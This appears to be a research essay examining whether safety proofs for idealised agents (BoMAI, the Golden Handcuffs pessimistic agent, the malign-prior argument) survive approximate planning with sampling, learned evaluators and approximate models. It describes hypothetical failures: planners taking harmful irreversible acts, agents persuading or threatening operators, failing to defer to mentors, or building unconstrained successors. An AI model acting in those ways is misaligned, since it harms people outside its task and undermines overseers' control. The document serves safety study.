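Sampling breaks the limit even when the evaluator is perfect. Because ρUCT updates the mixture during each simulation, its simulated futures have the same distribution as if it first drew a hypothesis according to posterior weight and then let that hypothesis predict everything. With $w=0.001$ and 100 simulations, the probability of never drawing $\nu$ is

$$0.999^{100}\approx 0.905.$$

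In about 90% of searches, then, the hypothesis has no effect. In the other 10%, it supplies at least one of the 100 results, so it counts for at least 1%, ten times its weight of 0.001. Its expected share is still exactly 0.001, but the agent acts on one search at a time.

The table shows three cases in which the agent either acts or does nothing. Doing nothing is worth 0, and the planner tries the act in all 100 simulations.

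| Value of acting, according to the rest | Value of acting, according to $\nu$ | Exact value | Estimate if $\nu$ is never drawn (90%) | Estimate if $\nu$ is drawn once (9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2,000 | −1.0 | +1.0 | −19.0 |
| +1 | −500 | +0.5 | +1.0 | −4.0 |
| −1 | +500 | −0.5 | −1.0 | +4.0 |

In the first row, exact expectimax does not act, because the danger is large enough to matter even at a weight of 0.001. The sampling planner acts about 90% of the time. If the act is irreversible and the agent faces the same choice again in the next cycle, the chance that it has acted by the end of that cycle is 99%.

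The last row shows steering in the sense of the malign-prior argument. The hypothesis predicts a large reward for an act that the rest of the mixture predicts to be harmful, but its weight is too small to change an exact planner's choice. The sampling planner performs the act whenever it draws the hypothesis, which happens in about one search in ten. The probability that it performs the act at least once in ten choices is 63%. The convergence claim for MC-AIXI doesn't cover irreversible acts like this one, because it assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake.

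Running more simulations reduces the error slowly. With the 500 simulations MC-AIXI used, the planner would still miss the hypothesis 61% of the time, and the rest of the time it would give the hypothesis at least twice its weight. The planner would have to simulate the act about 100,000 times to bring the typical error in the hypothesis's share of the simulations down to a tenth of its weight.

Sampling still limits the hypothesis's influence, because a search that never draws $\nu$ behaves as it would without $\nu$ in the mixture. In a search of $n$ simulations, $\nu$ can therefore change the decision with probability at most $1-(1-w)^n$, which is never more than $nw$. Sampling thus limits how often a shift occurs, but it allows much larger shifts than exact planning, which limits their size.

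Sampling error can also lead an agent to try an action that exact planning would always avoid. In the earlier example, the exact planner never took action A because of a hypothesis with a weight of 20%. A planner that runs 100 simulations of A, and knows that B is worth 50, prefers A whenever it samples the hypothesis 16 times or fewer. That happens in about 19% of searches, so the agent has an 88% chance of trying A within ten decisions. It then finds out if the prediction about A was false, but loses everything if the prediction was true.

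### A search that follows early results

UCT does not divide its simulations evenly among actions, so one unlucky draw can have a disproportionate effect. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, action A is worth 0.7 and action B is worth 0.6. The first simulation of A draws the hypothesis $\nu$, which has a weight of only 0.001 and predicts a return of 0. With an exploration constant of 0.25, the search spends the other 99 of its first 100 simulations on B. A's score is then only 0.54, while B's is 0.65, and the estimate of A still comes entirely from $\nu$.

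The search corrects a draw that is too optimistic. If A were worth 0.5 and the first simulation wrongly returned 1, the search would keep visiting A, and after six visits A's average would be 0.58, below B's. Such a search therefore magnifies predicted losses more than predicted gains. These errors are rare, since the first simulation of a given action draws $\nu$ only once in 1,000 searches. A hypothesis with most of the weight would not depend on a rare draw, because it could predict a D-chain, whose final prize exact expectimax would find and UCT would miss.

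### An evaluator trained on the mixture's predictions

The cut-off argument assumed a fixed evaluator. If the agent trains its evaluator on simulated futures, the hypothesis can influence the evaluator as well.

This can happen when the value network's training is out of date. Suppose $\nu$ had a weight of 30% when the agent trained the network, and later evidence reduced it to 0.1%. The search uses the new weight, but $\nu$ may still shift the network's estimates by up to 30% of the range of returns. If returns lie between 0 and 100, that is a shift of up to 30, compared with at most 0.1 if the values were exact. In the same way, the network that Tamassia and Böhmer trained on mazes kept estimating values for the old maze after they had moved the holes.

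The choice of training data can have the same effect. If the search spends much of its time on branches where $\nu$ predicts high rewards, $\nu$ might supply 10% of the training examples even though its weight is only 0.1%. A network that cannot tell those examples from ordinary ones will learn the average of the two kinds, so its estimates may shift by up to 10% of the range. A commenter on *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* describes a related but more ordinary risk: a value network used in MCTS may overfit and rate intermediate goals too highly.

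MC-AIXI avoids this problem because it uses random playouts. Suwandi notes that if an agent's learned evaluator differs from the true return, this adds an error that his bounds don't cover.

### When the mixture itself is approximate

Context tree weighting computes its mixture exactly, but a neural network trained to imitate a mixture would only approximate it. Suwandi studies how much such a model can mislead a planner. He assumes that, on data from some training policy, the model is within $\eta$ bits of the mixture in relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

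In one of his examples, the agent makes a series of choices between two actions. With 20 choices, there are about a million possible sequences. All but one of them give the agent a 50% chance of a reward of 1. The remaining sequence gives it a 25% chance, but the model predicts 75%. Training with random actions reaches that sequence about once in a million episodes, so the model's error adds less than a millionth of a bit to $\eta$. The planner picks that sequence because of the error, and its expected reward is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

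The posterior-weight limit gives no protection here, because nothing ties the model's predictions on such a branch to the weight of any hypothesis. Suwandi proves a different limit. For returns between 0 and 1, the model misjudges the value of a policy by at most

$$\delta+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the policy reaches a situation it visits more than $c$ times as often as the training policy did. With $c=100$ and $\eta=0.0001$, the second term is about 0.06. In the example, the planner's chosen sequence is a million times rarer in training, so either $c$ must be a million or $\delta$ is 1.

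Prediction error can also be large in rare environments. The total error in an environment of prior weight $w$ can grow in proportion to $\eta/w$, and if the agent's actions were also rare in training, the factors from the two kinds of rarity can multiply. Suwandi proves that this happens for infinitely many computable environments within a single universal mixture. The agent may therefore predict worst in an environment with low prior weight, even though its average error in training was tiny.

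### Is a bounded agent harder to steer?

Limited computation also hinders a hypothesis that contains a whole civilisation. *am i confused* argues that any usable substitute for the universal prior must return answers in finite time, so it must penalise programs that run for long. A program that simulates a universe, waits for life to evolve and then simulates other universes would be among the first eliminated. The post adds that a civilisation trying to simulate the program it lives in would always lag behind, so the moment it wanted to influence might already have passed.

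A commenter replies that a malign hypothesis only has to be more efficient than the algorithm searching for hypotheses, which is usually possible with practical algorithms. The commenter compares this to one of ten experts advising a government, who can guess whom it will trust without building a copy of it. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* similarly argues that a hypothesis need not represent a surrounding universe in detail, since it could reason abstractly about the probability of being in a simulation, and such reasoning can be short and fast. As a commenter on *Changing my mind* observes, a time limit would also exclude the honest hypothesis that simulates our universe in full. The winner might well be some efficient predictor with a prior of its own.

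Limited planning also gives some protection, much more against elaborate steering than against simple steering. An agent that looks four cycles ahead, without a learned evaluator, gives no weight to rewards or disasters predicted for the fifth, and it cannot follow a scheme that needs twenty coordinated steps. But a hypothesis can still steer such an agent by predicting a large reward for a single action in the next cycle, which even the shallowest search will find. The protection that sampling provides is also unreliable, because a search that usually ignores a weak hypothesis occasionally gives it ten times its weight.

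MC-AIXI cannot settle the question because its hypotheses only look up recent bits, at most about a hundred of them, and return a frequency. None of them could contain a civilisation or reason about the agent. Its good results in nine small domains show that a sampled search over a mixture can work, but they are not evidence about adversarial hypotheses. Suwandi's results are theorems and constructed counterexamples. He suggests using small test environments, where all values can be computed exactly, to measure how close trained predictors come to his worst cases. If such an environment included a hypothesis designed to mislead the planner, it would also test the effects of sampling.

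## Do safety proofs for exact agents hold for approximate planners?

Some researchers have designed idealised agents and proved that these agents eventually have no reason to seek power over the outside world. The agents are based on AIXI, so the proofs assume that an agent computes exact posterior weights and finds the best policy under its model. No real agent can do either. How much of a proof still holds for an approximate planner depends on which steps require these exact computations.

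### A boxed and short-sighted agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI acts by displaying short texts on a screen, and the operator types in replies and rewards between 0 and 1.

BoMAI works in episodes of $m$ steps and maximises reward only within the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining steps give 0 reward. Whatever the operator later does outside the room comes too late to affect that episode's reward, so an agent that understands its situation gains nothing from influencing the outside world. The paper calls such an agent unambitious. An ordinary reward maximiser, by contrast, could benefit from taking control of its own reward.

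BoMAI has to learn how its situation works. At the start of each episode it selects the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight, its world-model $\hat\nu$, and follows the policy that earns the most expected reward under it:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\hat\nu}(h).$$

BoMAI plans with one hypothesis at a time rather than a mixture. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions. The probability of such an episode depends on how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, and it falls to zero over time.

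The room alone does not make BoMAI unambitious, because BoMAI may learn the wrong world-model. In one world-model, the reward is the number the operator typed, and in another, it is the number the computer's memory holds later. Both fit the evidence equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But under the second, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that changes the memory.

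Cohen and colleagues want BoMAI to settle on a benign world-model, one whose predicted rewards match some feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by the current episode's actions. To favour such models, they penalise memory. Each world-model is a program with $\ell$ cells of memory available during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes, and its prior weight includes a factor $\beta^\ell$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A program that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more cells than one that leaves it frozen until the door opens.

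### The theorem and its assumptions

The benignity guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The true environment $\mu$ and the mentor's true policy both have positive prior weight. (The results about reward also require priors with finite entropy.)
- For small enough $\varepsilon$, any world-model that is not benign, but whose predictions under the agent's actual policy stay within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, needs more memory during an episode than $\mu$ does. This holds with probability 1.
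- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

Under these assumptions,

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}\Pr\bigl[\text{from some episode on, } \hat\nu \text{ is always benign}\bigr]=1.$$

The designers can make eventual benignity as likely as they want by choosing a harsh enough memory penalty. The theorem does not specify how many episodes this takes.

The argument depends mainly on the second assumption, and the evidence for it is thin. For each of ten simulated tasks on a public leaderboard, Cohen and colleagues took the smallest neural network that scored above the median. The widest layer had 20 units or fewer in the tasks with two or three state variables, and 400 and 1,600 units in the two tasks with 24. But these are mostly different tasks, whereas the assumption compares a model of the room with a model of the same room plus its surroundings. Cohen and colleagues offer the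 data only as a sign that experiments could test the assumption.

An unambitious agent can also be dishonest. The authors accept that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers instead of correct ones, and that it might threaten the operator with damage outside the room. They consider both less dangerous than an attempt to gain power, because operators can learn from a bad answer and try again, and can defeat a threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

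### Which steps need exactness

The proof has four steps, and the authors then draw a conclusion about behaviour:

1. As evidence accumulates, the predictions of the most probable world-model converge to the truth for whatever policy the agent follows. This step uses exact posterior weights but works for any policy, good or bad.
2. By the second assumption, an accurate world-model that is not benign needs more memory than $\mu$. This step involves neither posterior weights nor planning.
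3. World-models that need more memory than $\mu$ eventually stop being the most probable. The proof combines them all into one weighted average. The probability that the evidence favours this average over $\mu$ by a factor of $c$ infinitely often is at most $1/c$. If $\beta$ is small enough, the prior favours $\mu$ by more than $c$, so the average overtakes $\mu$ infinitely often with probability below $1/c$. This step also uses exact posterior weights and works for any policy.
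4. From some episode on, the chosen world-model is therefore accurate and needs no more memory than $\mu$. Only benign models fit that description.
5. An agent that plans with a benign world-model is unambitious. The paper states this without a formal proof, and it relies on the agent choosing its actions for their expected reward under that model and for no other reason.

An approximate planner can therefore have a benign world-model, provided it computes the posterior weights exactly. The approximation affects only the conclusion about behaviour.

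The posterior weights need not be exact either. Suppose the agent can only find a world-model whose posterior weight is within a factor of 10 of the highest. The third step still works if the prior favours $\mu$ by $10c$ instead of $c$, which a smaller $\beta$ achieves. In practice, though, the agent has to compare all the programs in its class, and a search that never generates $\mu$ or anything like it may be wrong by an arbitrarily large factor.

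The penalty is also severe. Suppose a world-model's prior weight is $2^{-K}\beta^\ell$, where $K$ is the length of its program in bits, and the program for $\mu$ has 1,000 bits. To bring the chance of failure below 1%, the third step needs a $\beta$ of about $2^{-1007}$. Each extra memory cell then reduces a world-model's prior weight by a larger factor than the entire program for the true environment does. The penalty applies to every cell that $\mu$ uses too, so its prior weight is tiny. The paper's bound on total exploration is inversely proportional to that weight, so it is finite but too large to be useful in practice.

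Another theorem uses the exact maximum over policies to show that BoMAI's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The proof relies on $\pi^*$ doing at least as well as the mentor's policy under $\hat\nu$. If the planner's policy falls short of the best by at most $\zeta$, the same argument shows that the agent's expected reward is eventually at least the mentor's minus $\zeta$.

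### A small planning error and a forbidden act

A small planning error can greatly increase the risk of harm while barely reducing expected reward. Suppose the operator asks for a research proposal, and BoMAI considers two. Plan A is sound and has an expected reward of 0.900. Plan B is the same proposal with an extra instruction that causes serious harm once the operator carries it out. The extra text makes the proposal slightly less readable, which lowers its expected reward to 0.899. An exact planner chooses A, but a planner with a planning error of 0.001 may choose B every time. Choosing B reduces expected reward by only 0.001 but raises the probability of harm from 0 to 1.

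A small planning error limits the probability of a forbidden act only if the act is costly under the agent's own model. If the act always lowers the expected reward by at least $\Delta$, a policy that commits it with probability $p$ loses at least $p\Delta$. This loss cannot exceed the planning error, so

$$p\le\frac{\zeta}{\Delta}.$$

| Cost of the forbidden act, $\Delta$ | Highest possible probability of the act when $\zeta=0.001$ |
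|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.001 or less | 100% |

Even in the first row, the risk adds up over many episodes. An act with a 1% chance per episode has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 100 episodes.

BoMAI's design keeps $\Delta$ small. A benign world-model assigns no reward to events outside the room, so the agent has no motive to cause or avoid harm there. The benignity guarantee therefore doesn't rule out harm, even for the exact agent, which breaks ties arbitrarily. If plans A and B both had an expected reward of 0.900, it might choose B even if B caused harm outside the room.

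That may be enough for some approximate planners. If a planner's mistakes are unrelated to outside consequences, it would pick a harmful text only by accident, and such texts are presumably rare among those that an operator would reward. But the theorem does not prove that the mistakes are unrelated to outside consequences, so this has to be assumed.

A learned value network can easily make an agent ambitious, meaning that it seeks reward beyond the current episode, even if its world-model is benign. The theorem covers the world-model, but a planner that searches a few steps and then uses a value network is also guided by that network. Suppose engineers train the network on returns that run past the end of the episode. The planner then considers a plan that gives up 0.1 of reward now to influence the operator in a way that raises the next episode's reward by 0.5. An exact BoMAI would reject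 this plan because it counts only the current episode's reward. A network that gives the next episode a quarter of full weight would value the later gain at 0.125, so the planner would accept the plan.

Engineers can avoid this mistake by ending the training returns when the door opens. Subtler errors would be harder to find. A search over many texts favours ones the evaluator overrates, an effect called the optimizer's curse, and if the evaluator learned from operators' reactions, those texts may well be unusually persuasive.

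### Near-optimal value in an uncertain world

Suwandi's analysis of agents that plan with a learned approximation $\rho$ of an ideal mixture $\xi$ also allows for a planning error. The agent's chosen policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy under $\rho$ by at most $\zeta$. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the loss under the ideal mixture satisfies

$$V_\xi^{\pi^*}-V_\xi^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\zeta+b_{\pi^*}+b_{\hat\pi},$$

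where $\pi^*$ is the best policy under $\xi$, and $b_\pi$ is his bound on how much the learned model misjudges the value of $\pi$. With a planning error of 0.01 and a bound of 0.06 for each policy, the agent loses at most 0.13.

The planning error $\zeta$ is added to the other terms, so a small error weakens the reward guarantee only slightly. But the theorem takes $\zeta$ as given, and any error from a learned evaluator is additional. The lookahead bound could provide a value for $\zeta$ in some discounted problems, though it would often be large.

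Suwandi then shows that a small loss in value does not imply safe behaviour in each possible world. His counterexample has two equally likely worlds and a single choice. Action 0 gives a reward of 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, and action 1 does the reverse. Under the ideal mixture both actions are worth 0.5, and the ideal planner breaks the tie in favour of action 0. The learned model also predicts 0.5 for action 0 but very slightly more for action 1, so the learned planner chooses action 1.

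If failure means a reward of zero, then in the first world the ideal agent never fails and the learned agent always does. This is true however small the model's error is, and the loss in average value is exactly zero. The learned agent is no more dangerous overall, since in the second world the roles are reversed. But a proof that the ideal agent is safe in the actual world would not hold for the learned agent.

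The counterexample depends on a tie. For a finite set of policies, Suwandi also proves that the agent chooses an optimal policy whenever the total bound, including $\zeta$, is smaller than the gap between the best value and the next best. For example, if the gap is 0.1 and no policy visits any situation more than 100 times as often as the training policy did, an exact planner chooses an optimal policy once the model's training error is below about 0.00007 bits. Like $\Delta$ in the research proposal's example, the gap is a property of the problem, so a designer who wants a safety margin has to create one.

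### A search depth that never becomes enough

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that a planner with a limited search depth can fail to come to act well by its own beliefs, even as it gathers evidence. The paper studies agents that treat themselves as part of the world and so predict their own actions as well as their percepts.

Their theorem concerns agents that plan a fixed number of steps $k$ ahead with a universal mixture. For any such $k$, there is a computable environment in which the agent never converges to the best response to its own beliefs, even though the true world is among its hypotheses. The result also covers agents that do not model themselves as part of the world. It disproves a 2023 conjecture by Catt and colleagues that one-step planners of this type would avoid the problem under all reasonable hypothesis classes.

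The failure is a planning error, because the theorem compares the agent's policy with the best one under the same beliefs. But the result requires a specially chosen reference machine, the universal computer that determines which hypotheses count as simple. The construction of this machine builds on earlier work by Leike and Hutter on "dogmatic beliefs". The theorem therefore rules out a general convergence proof for a fixed depth, but it does not show that ordinary agents get stuck. It is also about the quality of decisions, not harmful acts.

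Meulemans and colleagues also prove that if the planning depth grows without limit and the approximation error shrinks to zero, several such agents in a shared environment eventually settle into behaviour that is nearly optimal by each agent's own beliefs. Agents whose approximation stays fixed lack this guarantee.

BoMAI avoids this problem in principle because its episodes have a fixed length. A planner that searches all $m$ steps exactly doesn't need to estimate what happens after them. But if each action is one of a thousand possible texts, even five steps give $10^{15}$ action sequences before counting the operator's replies. A real version would therefore still have to prune its search or rely on an evaluator.

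### Making unfamiliar acts look costly

BoMAI is indifferent to harm outside the room. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead proposes an agent that expects to lose from doing anything unprecedented. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its hypotheses may predict rewards anywhere between $-L$ and 1, where $L$ is large. After long experience of rewards near 1, the agent expects that a new scheme could raise its reward only slightly but could lower it a great deal.

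The agent uses a universal mixture and normally follows the policy with the highest expected value, where value is a discounted average of future rewards. At random times, which become rarer, it hands control for a while to a trusted mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, so that it can learn from the results. A mentor also takes over whenever the highest expected value of any policy, $V^*_\xi$, is $-1$ or lower.

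The pessimism comes from the breadth of the mixture. For any simple event that has not yet happened, the mixture contains programs that agree with the evidence so far and predict a reward of $-L$ forever once the event occurs. Suppose that, just after the event, these programs have a total posterior weight of $p$. No other hypothesis can predict more than 1, so

$$V^*_\xi\;\le\;(1-p)\cdot1+p\cdot(-L)\;=\;1-(L+1)p.$$

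With $L=999$, a weight of 0.002 is enough to bring the value down to $-1$ and summon a mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen use this to prove that the optimising policy never causes a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has caused it. A program must be able to recognise the event from the history of actions and percepts. If the shortest such program has $K(E)$ bits, the guarantee holds when

$$L\ge2^{K(E)+C},$$

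where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the event or on $L$. Ignoring $C$, an event that takes 20 bits to recognise requires an $L$ of about a million. The guarantee is only as good as the mentors, since it does not prevent an event that they cause themselves.

The pessimistic agent cannot tell good novelties from bad ones, so it may also avoid useful things that no mentor has done. The paper bounds the expected number of steps on which low value makes the agent defer to a mentor by $\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac1{w_\mu}$, where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment. With $L=999$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a true environment of 1,000 bits ($w_\mu=2^{-1000}$), the bound is about 69 million steps. Because the bound is finite, the agent acts for itself almost all the time in the long run.

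In return, the design provides the gap in value that BoMAI lacks. When the guarantee covers an event, causing it for the first time has a value of at most $-1$. If the best available action is worth 0.9, the forbidden act is worth at least 1.9 less. A planning error of 0.019 would then limit the probability of the act at that decision to 1%. If the planner can keep its error small, this agent therefore has a safety guarantee.

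### How an overestimate could defeat the pessimism

The proof relies on exact planning twice. It assumes that the agent knows $V^*_\xi$ when it decides whether to call a mentor, and that the optimising policy takes an action that attains this value. The trigger only checks whether the best available action is good enough, so it doesn't test the action the agent chooses.

Suppose a familiar action is worth 0.9 and an unprecedented one is worth $-50$. The exact agent has a good option, so it takes the familiar action without calling a mentor. An approximate planner that wrongly values the unprecedented action at 0.95 also does not call a mentor, but it takes the dangerous action. Also checking the chosen action's value would not help, because the planner would use the same wrong estimate.

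Underestimating value would only make the agent call its mentors too often. But a learned evaluator is likely to overestimate it, which is dangerous. The agent never experiences a reward below 0, so a network trained on its real returns has no examples of the losses that the pessimism depends on.

For example, suppose the search calculates ten steps exactly and the evaluator predicts a reward of 1 for every later step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first ten steps make up 9.6% of the total weight. When $L=999$ and $p=0.002$, the exact value is $-1$, so a mentor should take over. But the planner's estimate is about 0.81, so the planner continues acting instead of deferring to the mentor.

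Engineers could instead train the evaluator on simulated futures from the mixture, but only about two in a thousand would come from a hypothesis with a weight of 0.002. A sampling search that runs 100 simulations likewise has an 82% chance of never drawing a pessimistic hypothesis. If it draws none and all the other hypotheses predict rewards of 1, the planner estimates the value at 1 and does not call a mentor.

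Raising $L$ does not solve this, because it lets an exact agent respond to hypotheses with smaller weights, which a sampling planner is even less likely to draw. With $L$ at a million, a hypothesis with a weight of 0.000002 is enough to stop the exact agent, but a planner with 1,000 simulations would fail to draw it 99.8% of the time. The posterior-weight limit offers little protection because Ebtekar and Cohen deliberately make the range of returns enormous.

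### A margin for deferring

Suwandi analyses a simplified version of this deferral rule, with a finite horizon. The ideal agent defers to a mentor when its best value is at or below a threshold $\theta$. The approximate agent compares its own score with the same threshold. If $b$ bounds the model's error for every policy under consideration, as a share of the range of returns, the two agents make the same decision whenever the ideal value is further from $\theta$ than

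$$(L+1)\,b+\zeta.$$

If the approximate agent raises its threshold by $(L+1)b$, it is guaranteed to defer whenever the ideal agent would. This guarantee assumes that the planner's score may be too low by up to $\zeta$ but never exceeds the true optimum under the learned model. A neural evaluator could produce scores above that optimum. If engineers could prove that its largest overestimate, not just its average one, is at most $u$, they could keep the guarantee by raising the threshold by a further $u$.

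The margin quickly becomes impractical. The Golden Handcuffs threshold is $-1$ and values cannot exceed 1, so a margin that raises the threshold by 2 or more makes the agent always defer. With $L=999$, this happens once $b$ reaches 0.002. With $L$ at a million, it happens once $b$ reaches about two millionths. Protection against more complex events requires a larger $L$ and therefore a proportionally more accurate model. The model must be this accurate for every policy the planner considers, including those that lead to situations rarely or never seen in training.

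Even correct deferral would not be enough to preserve Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee. In Suwandi's example with two worlds, suppose both agents defer when their best value is 0 or lower. Both expect at least 0.5, so neither defers, but in the first world one agent never fails and the other always does. Preserving the guarantee would also require control over what the agent does between deferrals, which Suwandi lists as an open problem. He notes that his example does not contradict their theorem, which has different assumptions.

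Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent is not computable and leave computable approximations to future work. They also mention that the agent might build a successor without the same pessimism, and that a mentor who later took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. Exact planning would not remove this danger.

### Ideal agents as design targets

Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that "BoMAI is not practical", since it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. They argue that researchers need a definite algorithm to analyse because "future AI" is too vague for proofs. They compare BoMAI to minimax, which nobody can run in full on chess, and argue that nobody could have conceived of AlphaZero without minimax.

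The comparison only partly supports their case. Minimax gave the designers of game programs a target, and the programs became superhuman. But they lack minimax's guarantee, as KataGo's losses to the cyclic adversary show. An approximation of BoMAI might likewise behave well in ordinary use but fail when something leads it into situations where its evaluator is wrong.

Still, work on the ideal agent has produced knowledge that applies to real ones. In the memory cell problem, for example, analysis showed that BoMAI's own model could differ from the diagram of its setup. The diagram shows no way for outside events to affect the current reward, so someone relying on it might have concluded that the agent was safe. Engineers who build a boxed agent with neural networks would face the same problem.

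Some parts of the designs also do not depend on how well the agent plans. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass chamber surrounded by layers of near-vacuum and concrete, intended to stop the operator from sending information out during an episode. If the chamber works, it works even when the agent plans badly. A mentor's authority to take over at random times does not depend on the planner's estimates either, unlike the trigger that uses $V^*_\xi$. An engineer with an approximate planner has more reason to trust these external controls than a guarantee that depends on the agent's calculations.

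The proofs also show what those calculations would have to achieve. For BoMAI, the evaluator must not reward effects beyond the episode, and something other than expected reward must break near-ties in favour of harmless plans. For the pessimistic agent, the planner must give rare hypotheses with enormous losses their full weight, which might mean searching for them deliberately instead of relying on random sampling. Engineers could check these requirements in the small test environments that Suwandi suggests.
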